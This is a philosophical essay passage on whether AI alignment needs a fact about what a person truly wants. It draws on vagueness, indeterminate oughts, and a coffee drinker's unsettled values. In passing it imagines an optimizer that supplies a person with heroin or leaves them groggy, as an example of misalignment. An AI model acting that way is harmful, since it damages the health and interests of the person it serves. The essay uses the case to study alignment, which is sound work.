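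The stakes also matter. The philosopher Ruth Chang imagines Jack, who has to sort people into bald and not bald and comes to a borderline case. Nothing depends on the answer, so Williams accepts that Jack might as well flip a coin. But flipping a coin to decide who does forced labour seems callous, even if that question has no definite answer either. Williams's earlier paper suggests one explanation. An act might be permissible but still open to another kind of criticism, for example that it is reckless, and Levi's rule might describe how to avoid that.

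Even if no fact settles what the person wants, the two outcomes differ in ways that don't depend on an interpretation. Someone will have different health, friends and chances of survival if an optimizer supplies them with heroin than if it keeps them away from the drug. These differences count against the claim that neither outcome can be worse for the person. If the optimizer's designers say that no fact favoured either reading, that explains why supplying the heroin wasn't definitely wrong, but it doesn't give a reason for supplying it.

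There is no settled theory of how to make such choices. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, compares three approaches to moral decisions under indeterminacy and says it isn't yet clear which is correct. Caprice, or choosing arbitrarily, may turn out to be all that morality requires. Even then, a defender of Davidson would have shown only that the choice of interpretation isn't an error. The person may still gain or lose a great deal from it.

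### Can an AI be aligned with someone whose values are unsettled?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want. Some people argue that this goal makes sense only if there is a fact about what each person wants overall. Without one, they say, there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with someone, and so no alignment problem. Since there clearly is a problem, they conclude that there must be such a fact.

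This argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because some of these questions can have answers even if others don't. No exact number of hairs separates people who are bald from people who aren't, but many people are definitely bald. Similarly, an AI that leaves the coffee drinker groggy every morning is misaligned on both the enjoyment and craving readings. If it buys coffee, there may be no definite answer about whether it is aligned. There can be an alignment problem without a single correct set of values, because an AI can do things that are bad on every admissible reading.

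Steiner, who denies that people have a unique set of true values, also treats alignment as a real problem. Steiner argues that optimization makes acceptable interpretations of a person diverge. If so, an AI could become less clearly aligned as it becomes more powerful, even if its designers made no factual mistakes.

People who believe that each person has one true set of values might reply that these are the values we would reach by revising our ideas about what we want as we learn more. But the result may depend on what we experience first. The coffee drinker might go a month without coffee and never want it again, or spend that month learning about rare beans and become an enthusiast. An optimizer that arranges the month would also influence which values the person ends up with.

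*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that alignment shouldn't treat human preferences as basic, either in its assumptions about people or in its account of what matters. If this is right, an AI might have a standard to meet even where a person's preferences are indeterminate, such as what a good doctor or a good friend would do.

Designers who replace preferences with principles will still have to interpret the principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a principle can be clear and still not determine what to do in a particular case. "Respect the person's autonomy" might require leaving the coffee drinker's habits alone, or freeing the drinker from a craving that overrides their judgment.
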